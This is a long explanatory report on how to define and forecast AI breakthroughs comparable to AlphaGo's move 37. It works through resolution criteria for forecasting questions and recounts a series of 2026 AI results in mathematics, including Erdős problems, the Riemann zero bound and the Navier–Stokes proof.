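# Forecasting when AI will make breakthroughs like AlphaGo's move 37 in science, medicine and code

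## Move 37 and the forecasts that borrow its name

Move 37 is a move in the board game Go that the computer program AlphaGo played on March 10, 2016, against Lee Sedol of South Korea, then one of the strongest players in the world. Professionals who watched the game at first suspected a mistake but later admired the move. People who work on AI now use "move 37" to mean a new and correct result, produced by AI, that leading experts did not expect but then take up in their own work. Forecasts of such breakthroughs are now common, but forecasters disagree about when they will come, whether science, medicine or programming will see them first, and how much help AI will need from human experts.

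### The second game

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules fit on a page, but Demis Hassabis points out in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the number of possible positions is about 1 followed by 170 zeros, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, the Google-owned company that built AlphaGo. The program played Lee in a five-game match in Seoul and won the first game.

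AlphaGo played black in game two. Go players number both sides' moves together, so move 37 was AlphaGo's nineteenth stone. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it down towards the edge. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo did it on the fifth, which by conventional reckoning gives the opponent too much territory underneath.

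*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects stories about AI surprising its makers. In it, David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo and was in Seoul, recalls that some players thought the person placing stones for the program had misplaced the stone. Marc Lanctot, another DeepMind researcher, was following the game in the London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the moves. Baker paused in surprise and said the move was not one to expect in a human game. The people in the room spent the next hour or two guessing at AlphaGo's plan.

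Hassabis writes that, about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Lee resigned after move 211, and AlphaGo went on to win the match four games to one.

Silver, Lanctot and Hassabis worked on AlphaGo or for its maker, so their view of how much move 37 decided deserves slightly less weight. Players' later games are better evidence. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined decades of professional games and found that after superhuman Go programs appeared, human play improved and players tried more moves nobody had played before. This finding concerns Go programs in general, so it cannot isolate the effect of move 37.

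Accounts of move 37 usually cite DeepMind's estimate that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance a human would have played it. El Balad, an Arabic-language news site, repeated the figure in August 2026 from a *Wall Street Journal* article on the move's tenth anniversary. The figure measures how unusual a move is, and most moves that people almost never play are bad. Cade Metz of *Wired* reported in 2016 that AlphaGo had given the same odds for Lee's move 78 in game four, which turned that game around and led to his only win of the match.

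### How AlphaGo arrived at the move

Silver, Huang and colleagues described the design in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, published in *Nature* in January 2016. A stronger version with a similar design played Lee two months later. The design's main parts are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs fit the data.

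The first network proposes moves. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players on an internet Go server to predict the move the player chose, and it was right 57 percent of the time. It assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, which is where a figure like 1 in 10,000 comes from.

Imitation alone would have left AlphaGo at roughly the level of the people it imitated, so DeepMind had the network play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves slightly more likely and the loser's slightly less likely. This is called reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error with a score at the end. The improved network beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games.

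Self-play also supplied the training data for a second network, which evaluates positions. DeepMind generated 30 million more games, took one position from each and trained the network to predict the winner from that position alone. The training target was the game's final result, so conventional wisdom about the third and fourth lines had no direct part in it.

When it is AlphaGo's turn to move, a search combines the two networks. The program walks down a tree of possible continuations again and again, and at each step it picks the move with the highest value of

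Q + c × P / (1 + N)

P is the probability from the first network, N is the number of times the search has already tried the move, Q is the average evaluation of the positions the move led to, and c is a factor common to all moves in that position. At the end of each walk, the program evaluates the position it has reached with both the judging network and a quick playout to the end of the game. It averages the two results and uses that average to update Q for every move along the path. When its search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the largest N.

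The search can end up choosing an outlandish move even when its P is very low. Say a natural-looking move has P = 0.3, the outlandish one has P = 0.0001, and Q is equal for both. At first the search visits only the natural move, but the bonus for that move shrinks with each visit. After 2,999 visits it is 0.3 / 3,000 = 0.0001, the same as for the untried outlandish move, which the search then tries. If the positions that follow evaluate well, the move's Q rises and the search keeps returning to it. AlphaGo searched many thousands of lines per move, enough to override the first network's prediction of what a human would play, and this is presumably what happened at move 37.

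Silver, Huang and colleagues also found that the network trained purely on human games worked better inside the search than the version improved by self-play. They guessed that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves. The published design therefore relied on human games to learn which moves to consider, while much of its ability to evaluate positions came from self-play.

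DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, did not need human games. It started from random play and trained for 40 days. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Silver describes watching it rediscover corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then replace some of them with its own, which professionals now study. He sees the process as millions of very small discoveries, each kept because it won games and then used as a starting point for the next.

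Move 37 depended on three conditions. The rules of Go are fixed and completely known, so a computer can simulate the game without error. Every finished game has a clear winner, so nobody needs to judge whether a move was interesting. And practice games are easy to generate in practically unlimited numbers. Similar surprises followed in other areas where these conditions held. The poker program Libratus, which beat top professionals in 2017, would sometimes bet thousands of dollars into a pot of one or two hundred. Good players had associated such bets with bad play, but according to Noam Brown, who worked on the program, they have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

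Outside games, a field can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. Pushmeet Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, explains that protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape, suited DeepMind because it had a vast space of possible answers, a clear and measurable goal, and plenty of data. But unlike in Go, unlimited practice was impossible, because finding the shape of one protein in the laboratory could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. DeepMind relied instead on structures that experimenters had spent decades collecting. A forecaster who expects a move 37 breakthrough in some field should ask how much each attempt costs there and how long it takes to get a score.

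### From a Go move to a forecast

DeepMind's leaders saw the match from the start as a sign of what AI could do in science. Hassabis writes that he knew the technology was ready for scientific problems the moment AlphaGo won in Seoul. Kohli, who set up the company's science programme, cites move 37 as proof that AI could go beyond human intuition.

In January 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had also led AI work at Tesla, came close to defining the phrase in a post on X. He used "move 37" for the moment when an AI trained by trial and error finds actions that are new and surprising and that even experts recognise as brilliant only in hindsight. In his view, this required large-scale reinforcement learning and could never come from imitating experts. He also saw faint early signs of it outside games, in the language models of that winter that had learned to reason at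 length before answering.

People have used the term loosely ever since, so someone who predicts "a move 37 in medicine" could mean any of several things. Hassabis credits AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind program that found a new way to multiply matrices, with a "Move 37 moment". But he says true invention would require an AI to come up with a game as deep and elegant as Go, whereas AlphaGo only found a new strategy within Go. According to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the comparison in April 2026 for a single result, the company's model solving one of the many problems left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. By August, according to El Balad, the *Wall Street Journal* was describing such moments as a familiar occurrence.

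In October 2025, Brockman expected models to solve hard problems in coding, materials science and medicine within the next year, either independently or with top researchers, according to a paraphrase in TBPN Digest's *Greg Brockman on Move 37* (2025), which summarises a segment of the technology talk show TBPN. The show's hosts objected that the evidence so far was about speed. In their view, a physics professor who uses AI to solve a three-month problem in twenty minutes has not produced a move 37, because a leading expert could have reached the same answer. A year later, OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts on 400 problems, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz*, but the most famous results were in mathematics and theoretical computer science rather than the fields Brockman had named.

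### Probabilities, base rates and resolution criteria

A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that a stated event will happen by a stated date. The paraphrase of Brockman's forecast has a date but no probability, and "expects" could mean anything from 55 to 95 percent. A single outcome rarely shows whether a forecaster has good judgment, since someone who said 70 percent may have judged well even if the event didn't happen. With stated probabilities, readers can check a forecaster's record over many forecasts, because events rated at 70 percent should happen about seven times in ten.

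The usual starting point for such a number is a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. If something happened in 3 of the last 12 years, 25 percent is a sensible first guess for next year. For events that have never happened, this method gives zero, which is almost always too confident. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by estimating the chance as (s + 1) / (n + 2), where s is the number of successes and n the number of tries. No successes in ten years gives 1/12, or about 8 percent.

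Base rates fail when the method behind the events changes. No program had beaten a professional Go player on a full-size board without a handicap until October 2015, when AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to nil. Something similar happened in poker. According to Dharna and colleagues, Brown recalls that people saw AI lose in 2015 and concluded that it was a long way from threatening professionals.

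Counting only successes causes a different problem. Dharna and colleagues present 26 cases of AI surprising its makers, which is good evidence that such surprises occur. But we can't calculate a base rate from these cases, because nobody counted the projects in which AI did nothing surprising.

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether the event in a forecast has happened. They have to specify what counts, by when, and who or what settles a dispute. In Brockman's case, someone would have to decide what makes a problem "hard" and whether a medical problem is "solved" when a molecule works in mice or when patients recover in a trial. They would also have to decide whether "and" requires a result in all three fields or in at least one. If each field had a 50 percent chance of a qualifying result, independently of the others, the chance of success would be 12.5 percent for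 all three (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) and 87.5 percent for at least one. Because the same models work in all three fields, the outcomes would tend to go together, so the two figures would be closer, but probably still far apart. Allowing AI to work with top researchers also makes the forecast easier to satisfy.

Brockman's later forecasts are no easier to score. In November 2026 he predicted real results, significant advances and important impacts in biology, health and curing disease within 12 to 18 months, according to Semana's *Brockman, presidente de OpenAI, sorprendió con declaración inesperada sobre la IA*. These terms are vague enough that when the 18 months end in May 2028, an optimist and a sceptic could both think the same events had proved them right.

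In October 2025, senior OpenAI staff, including Kevin Weil, the head of its science team, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to several unsolved mathematical problems. Mathematicians replied that the model had found existing solutions in old papers, and the staff deleted their posts, according to The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*. The problems came from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks Erdős's questions, and "open" there meant that Bloom knew of no solution. Because the term is vague, GPT-5's results would have satisfied a forecast that asked for answers to problems listed as open on that site, but not one that asked for answers to problems nobody had solved.

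## Deciding what would count as a comparable breakthrough

To put a probability on "a move 37 in medicine", forecasters first have to turn the metaphor into a yes-or-no question. Move 37 suggests four tests. The result must be new and correct, leading experts must not have expected it, and they must then use it in their own work. This report calls a result that passes all four a move 37 breakthrough.

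### The four tests

Newness is hard to define. Within a few dozen moves, almost every game of Go reaches a position that has never occurred before, so most moves are new in a trivial sense. Move 37 was new because of the idea behind it, a shoulder hit on the fifth line at that stage of a game. Outside Go, the usual problem is that a solution that seems new may be an old one that people have forgotten, as OpenAI's staff found with the Erdős problems in 2025. Google DeepMind had the same problem when it ran Aletheia, an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools), on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that one problem from 1980 was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 exam for selecting China's mathematical olympiad team, and they left it out of their count.

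Nobody can prove that a move on a full-size Go board is correct. AlphaGo won the game, and the stone it placed at move 37 proved useful a hundred moves later. That is good evidence, but players sometimes win after poor moves. Mathematics allows a much stricter check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. This confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that a person still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. A statement can differ widely from what people meant by it. When Feng and colleagues graded 200 of Aletheia's answers, which were in ordinary mathematical prose rather than Lean, they found 63 correct under some reading of the question but only 13 correct under the intended one.

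Move 37 passes the third test most clearly, because experts showed their surprise before they knew how the game would end. A forecast should say whether experts must be surprised by the result itself or by the fact that AI found it, since one can be surprising without the other. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had shown that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allow a singularity, a point where the flow becomes infinitely fast. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the mathematician Diego Córdoba recalls that nobody believed in such a singularity ten years ago, but that results from 2013 onwards had begun to change minds. So the answer was no longer a great shock to specialists, and it was more surprising that AI had found it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the president of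 the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for solving this problem, said AI was very far from contributing anything serious to problems of this kind.

Uptake takes the longest. Go players changed their habits over years, and mathematicians may face a similar wait. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude, and the communities around Lean certified it the next day. But the Fields Medal winner James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A forecast that includes uptake therefore needs a later deadline or a countable proxy, such as five papers that use the result, published by independent groups within two years.

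### Speed and novelty

Many results that people have compared to move 37 were things an expert would have done anyway, only later. The hosts of TBPN ruled these out because they thought a move 37 had to be something a leading expert would never have thought of. Besides the physics professor with the three-month problem, they discussed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom GPT-5 had helped past an obstacle in his research that would otherwise have taken another hour or two. They also noted that modern science already uses computers throughout, from digital lab notebooks to automated pipetting, so a model that speeds up a known approach continues an old trend.

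The hosts' own reply is that speed may matter more than novelty. According to TBPN Digest, they thought even a 2 percent speed-up in scientific discovery would be enormous and would justify investment in AI without any move 37. At that rate, fifty years of discoveries would arrive in forty-nine. The physics professor's speed-up was far larger, since doing three months of full-time work (about 500 hours) in twenty minutes is about 1,500 times faster. If AI could do that across a whole field, problems that would have taken a century might be solved within weeks, and few people would care whether the work was novel.

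The hosts are right about the metaphor, since people admired move 37 for its novelty rather than its speed. But their test is impossible to apply, because nobody can show that experts would *never* have thought of something, and given enough centuries they might have thought of almost anything. A time limit makes the test usable. Before a result appears, forecasters can ask specialists how likely people are to find it without AI in the next ten years, and count it as novel only if they said, for example, less than 10 percent. This defines novelty as a very large speed-up, which loses part of the original idea but gives a judge something to check. A forecaster who cares about the practical effects of AI should ask a separate question about speed.

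### Hassabis's ladder

Demis Hassabis has for years described three levels of creativity in talks and interviews. The lowest is interpolation, which means recombining or averaging known examples, as when a program that has seen a million pictures of cats draws a new cat. The second is extrapolation, which means going beyond the examples while staying within given rules. He puts move 37 at this level. The highest is invention, such as coming up with Go itself. He has also proposed a test in physics, which is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

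The ladder helps because people who argue about whether AI has had its move 37 are often thinking of different rungs. Someone who objects that AI has not yet produced a theory like relativity is asking for more than AlphaGo delivered. Mathematics fits the middle rung well. Feng and colleagues compare it to a game in which mathematicians agree on the axioms as starting points and valid deductions as legal moves. On that view, proving an existing conjecture, even a famous one, is a discovery within given rules. Inventing a new branch of mathematics would be closer to the top rung.

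The boundary between the two lower rungs is blurry, as one of Aletheia's better results shows. A group of mathematicians had worked out some examples of numbers called eigenweights but did not know how to calculate all of them. Aletheia calculated them all using known techniques from algebraic combinatorics, a field the group was unfamiliar with. This looks like recombination, but it answered questions that the specialists had left open. In an earlier, easier case that the group had already solved, they preferred an AI model's proof to their own and used it in their paper instead. A modest result can come close to passing all four tests, so a forecaster also needs some measure of a result's size.

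### A scale for autonomy and significance

Feng and colleagues propose such a measure for mathematics, modelled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. It grades each result twice.

The first grade is for autonomy. H means people produced the core of the work and AI helped with minor tasks such as searching the literature or writing routine proofs. C means both contributed something essential. A means AI produced the core without essential human intervention, though people may have set the problem and written the final paper. If a conversation with an AI model leads a mathematician to the key idea, but the model makes no mathematical contribution, the result gets an H, even if it might never have happened without the conversation.

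The second grade is for significance:

| Level | Criterion | DeepMind's autonomous results at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0, negligible novelty | Suitable for an olympiad or a doctoral student's exercise | Four Erdős problems |
| 1, minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a professional research paper | One Erdős problem |
| 2, publication grade | Publishable in a research journal in good standing | The eigenweights paper |
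| 3, major advance | Published in one of the top five general mathematics journals | None |
| 4, landmark breakthrough | Of importance to a whole generation, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | None |

A company that grades its own work has reason to be generous, so these modest grades make the scale more credible. But they date from early 2026, and AI has since produced much bigger results. Alpöge says that he chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and that Claude supplied key steps, so the proof would probably be a C4.

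"An A3 result by the end of 2028" is a far better forecasting question than "a move 37 in mathematics", but it still has problems. Level 2 covers nearly everything mathematicians publish, from very minor papers to extremely influential ones. Level 3 depends on journals that may take more than a year to review a paper. Nobody can be sure a result belongs at level 4 until some time has passed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids this wait by rating open problems before anyone solves them, on a scale that runs from "moderately interesting" through "solid result" and "major advance" to "breakthrough".

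Other sciences have no agreed top five journals, and their classifications tend to describe AI systems rather than results. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) sorts the AI used in research into specialised tools, assistants, agents, and systems that run physical experiments with robots, and treats assistants and agents as points on a continuum of autonomy. Knowing that a laboratory used an agent doesn't show who had the decisive idea. A judge would also need a record like the interaction cards that Feng and colleagues published with some of their papers, which list what people asked, what the AI answered and who did the remaining work.

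### How LEAP defines "substantially assist"

The most carefully worded question of this kind comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI forecasts. In August and September 2025, the institute's researchers asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. In 2000, the Clay Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of these seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier-Stokes problem.

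Under the full rule in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), five mathematicians who specialise in the field of the solved problem judge what AI contributed. The assistance counts as substantial if a majority agree that the contribution was original and important, and that people were unlikely to have made it without AI. AI need not have worked alone, and one essential step might be enough.

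The question requires only a majority of the five specialists to agree, but the Forecasting Research Institute's own interview about it leaves out the word "majority". If each specialist has a 70 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that at least three agree is about 84 percent, while the chance that all five agree is about 17 percent. The real gap would be smaller, because specialists in one field talk to each other and their votes would not be independent.

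LEAP's question also requires "credible reports by CMI", the Clay Institute, that AI has found a solution, or that people who testify to substantial AI assistance have. Without such reports, the answer is no, whatever the five mathematicians think.

### The Clay Institute's conditions

Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute will consider a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it.

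The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which the board adopted in 2018, normally requires a solution to appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. The two-year wait begins with that publication, not when a proof is posted online or successfully checked in Lean. The institute can relax some requirements for the outlet if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct, but this exception does not cover the wait. To judge whether mathematicians have accepted the solution, the institute may consider papers, conferences and awards concerning it.

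Once a solution meets these conditions, the institute decides whether it deserves detailed study. If it does, the institute appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, to report within "a reasonable time". It may also recommend sharing the prize with the author of earlier work on which the solution crucially depends. That could matter for Navier-Stokes, because Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's agents relied heavily on a strategy by Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

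The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* The institute has not decided whether to pay for the Riemann proof. It can change its rules at its sole discretion, so a long-range forecast should allow some chance of a change.

### One proof under five rules

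An invented example avoids the real dispute over who did what for Navier-Stokes. Suppose a company posts its AI's proof of a Millennium Prize Problem online on September 15, 2026. The AI worked without human help but built on a strategy that two mathematicians had already published. Lean confirms the proof within a week, and mathematicians agree that the Lean statement matches the problem. A leading journal referees the paper for 13 months and publishes it in October 2027. Did AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027?

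| Rule | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A computer check, with experts confirming the statement | Yes | Both happened in September 2026 |
| AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Probably yes | The journal was in time, but a judge could object to the borrowed strategy |
| LEAP's rule, if a public statement by the Clay Institute is enough | Perhaps | It depends on what the institute says and how the five specialists vote |
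| LEAP's rule, if the solution must meet the Clay Institute's conditions | No | The two-year wait ends in October 2029 |
| The Clay Institute awards the prize | No | It must also finish its own examination |

The second rule resembles one on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the result to appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. If refereeing took three months longer, the answer would change from yes to no.

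Under the last two rules, the forecast is mostly a matter of counting dates. Even if the journal had published the proof on the day it went online, the wait would have lasted until September 2028. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (someone who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments) and a co-author of the LEAP paper, used the same reasoning in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave the earlier LEAP date, the end of 2027, a 2 percent chance because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by then. A deadline of 2030 would leave the imaginary proof 14 months after its wait, which may not be enough. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before AI, seven years passed between publication and the institute's announcement that the solution had met its conditions.

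Both readings of LEAP's rule are defensible. The rule refers to reports that a solution "has been found" and doesn't mention a prize or a waiting period. Bridson called the Riemann proof "an announcement of historic significance", according to IBTimes Australia, and a lenient judge might accept a slightly stronger statement as a credible report. A strict judge would say that the institute reports a solution only after applying its own procedure. Asking the institute won't settle the matter, because its rules forbid it to accept requests to recognise a solution's status.

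### When forecasters answer different questions

Forecasters can agree about AI and still give very different numbers if they read a question differently. In LEAP's survey, people with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful acceleration of joint work by people and AI as "substantial assistance". Those with low forecasts tended to read the phrase narrowly, and many cited the two-year wait. Part of the apparent disagreement about AI therefore came from how people read the question. If half a panel reads a question loosely and says 80 percent, and the other half reads it strictly and says 2 percent, the average of 41 percent isn't anyone's forecast under either reading.

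Careful drafting reduces ambiguity in forecasting questions but doesn't eliminate it. Murphy and colleagues vetted their questions extensively but still dropped one about AI in school classrooms from their analysis because forecasters had understood it in opposite ways. Mayland warns that a poorly defined question can leave "100 people forecasting 100 different questions". Some questions also include a condition that can't be met. The prediction market question *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, on Manifold, accepts either a peer-reviewed paper or an "officially accepted CMI submission", but the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) does not take submissions.

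A forecaster stuck with an ambiguous question can put the ambiguity into the number. Take LEAP's 2027 question and suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the judge will accept a public statement from the Clay Institute. If the judge does, the chance of a yes is 90 percent, and otherwise it is 1 percent. The forecast is then

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.277

or about 28 percent. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a lenient judge, so another AI breakthrough would barely change it, while one clarifying sentence from the organisers could move it to 90 percent or to 1.

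Laboratory science and medicine have no list of famous problems with formal rules for awarding a million-dollar prize, so forecasts there rely more on panels. For example, to decide whether a drug counts as AI-discovered, LEAP's staff first check the company's reports and, if those leave doubt, ask at least five outside specialists to vote. For its broadest questions, LEAP has forecasters predict the panel's opinion, asking what share of its experts will say at the end of 2030 that AI progress has been rapid. This guarantees an answer, but forecasters must predict what experts will think as well as what AI will do.

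## The record in mathematics

Nearly all of AI's major results in mathematics date from 2026. In January, AI models were answering minor questions that few people had worked on. By early December they had settled two Millennium Prize Problems and a famous question about four-dimensional spheres. People contributed many ideas to some of these proofs and almost none to others. Some less famous results pass the four tests more clearly than the most famous ones do.

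### Small Erdős problems

Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand questions, from passing puzzles to famous conjectures. On January 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved a tightened version of number 728 on Bloom's website, and Aristotle, another AI tool, translated the proof into Lean. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner at the University of California, Los Angeles, keeps a public list of such results. According to The Decoder, he judged that the AI had worked "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on a first attempt. Unlike the solutions OpenAI's staff had celebrated three months earlier, this one did not come from an old paper. Later in January, GPT-5.2 Pro solved another Erdős problem, which Tao called perhaps the most unambiguous case so far.

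Tao's caveats about these results still matter to forecasters. Erdős problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, so the number solved is a poor measure of ability. People also publicise successes and rarely publish failures. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database that counts both. According to The Decoder, it shows a success rate of one to two percent, with most successes on the easier problems. Aletheia's rate was similar, at just under 2 percent (13 correct answers from 700 problems). By then AI had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the "solved" column since October 2025, but Scientific American found that most of this help was literature searching.

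A better result came in spring. Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of Erdős problem 1196, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. People who had tried it began by rephrasing it in terms of probability. The model kept the original terms, but Tao told Nature that its solution implicitly linked numbers and probability. Earlier AI solutions of Erdős problems had not impressed Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, but he called this one "reasonably interesting".

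### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n, because each point has four nearest neighbours and every pair involves two points. A grid can do better if people count a longer distance and then shrink the whole picture until that distance is 1. The number 65, for instance, is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65, which makes about 8n pairs. By choosing ever better distances as the grid grows, Erdős reached

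n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent exceeds 1 but sinks back towards 1 as n grows, because log log n increases without limit, though very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most specialists agreed.

On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. However small δ is, such arrangements eventually have more pairs than the grid, because their exponent doesn't shrink as n grows. The AI's proof gave no value for δ, but within days Will Sawin of Princeton showed that 0.014 works. The best known upper limit on the exponent is still 4/3, from 1984, so the exact exponent remains unknown.

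The model constructed its points using algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the whole numbers. Points on a square grid correspond to one such system, the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The natural way to generalise Erdős's construction is to pick one richer system and then let the number of points grow. Sawin explained that every system people pick this way gives essentially the same bound, so they have no reason to try a whole sequence of them. The model instead worked through a sequence of increasingly complicated systems while keeping the size of its numbers bounded, and relied on known theorems to show that suitable systems exist.

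OpenAI says it gave a general-purpose model a collection of Erdős problems without aiming it at this one. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, simplified it and published their comments. One of them, Jacob Tsimerman, had tried to construct a counterexample and failed. The Fields medalist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top general journals. This suggests a rating of A3, a major advance by AI alone, on the scale Feng and colleagues proposed. Litt called the proof the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself, rather than as a sign of what might come.

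Gowers was still relieved that it was a disproof. He had first thought that AI had *proved* the conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. He thought a machine might find a counterexample by trying many things, whereas a proof would have needed a major new idea. To make this comparison more precise, he proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Here the first hint would be "look for a counterexample", which is short but very helpful to people who believe the conjecture. Gowers guessed that the whole series would be fairly short, and shorter than for the best human work on a related problem. He didn't expect this comfort to last, and bet that AI would soon solve many problems that are harder to explain away.

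### From a failed attempt to a new theorem

The next large result was also a counterexample. On July 19, Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps built from polynomials. It held that if a certain expression computed from the map's derivatives is the same nonzero number everywhere, other polynomials can undo the map. A counterexample is an explicit formula that anyone can test with algebra. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that mathematicians had verified this one by the next morning.

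That same month, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at a far more ambitious goal, proving the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that, apart from one well-understood family, all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) lie on a single vertical line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Before the second session, Sumner urged it to take a leap of faith, and Claude replied that more confidence would not solve the problem.

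In that session, about 60 copies of Claude worked for a day and a half. They proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros lie on the line, but did not prove the hypothesis. The previous record was 41.6 percent, up from 40 percent in 1989. According to Anthropic, Sumner contributed little beyond encouragement, and Claude got the result by combining two recent lines of work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Two of the company's mathematicians studied the proof, two outside experts examined it at short notice, and Claude helped formalize it in Lean. Even 100 percent would not have settled the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros and a vanishing share of them could still lie off the line.

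Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine, a specialist in the zeta function, gave up on Claude's paper after a couple of hours. "It was too complicated — it was not human," he told Live Science in *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*. He then read the published articles that Claude had drawn on and noticed that one extra constraint made much of the difficult mathematics unnecessary. His far simpler proof gives the same percentage. It also gives a new result, that at most 11 percent of the zeros are both off the line and not simple (a simple zero is one where the function crosses zero without flattening out). James Maynard said that Lamzouri's argument makes everything conceptually clearer for specialists, but he also valued the new ideas in Claude's version.

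Claude's bound is much less famous than the results that followed, but experts used it almost immediately. Forecasters who track only whether AI solves the stated problem can miss useful intermediate results like this one.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Clay Institute's description of the Navier–Stokes problem contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles the problem. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force on it always keeps flowing smoothly, in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats itself (B). Under C and D, which cover the same two settings, the smooth flow breaks down for some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force.

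OpenAI's agents proved C and D. In their solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms and spirals inwards, becoming thinner and faster. Its speed grows without bound in a finite time, but the energy stays finite throughout. The hard part was making huge terms in the equations cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. The proof does not show what happens to a fluid with no outside force.

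OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company reached its result. On September 1 its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Separate groups of agents received different versions of each problem, so some looked for proofs and others for disproofs. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them first solved an easier problem in about 50 hours, showing that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can produce a singularity even without an outside force.

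The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on September 5, 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean. People chose the problem, moved the computing power and decided when to share ideas, but by OpenAI's account the ideas they passed on came from the agents.

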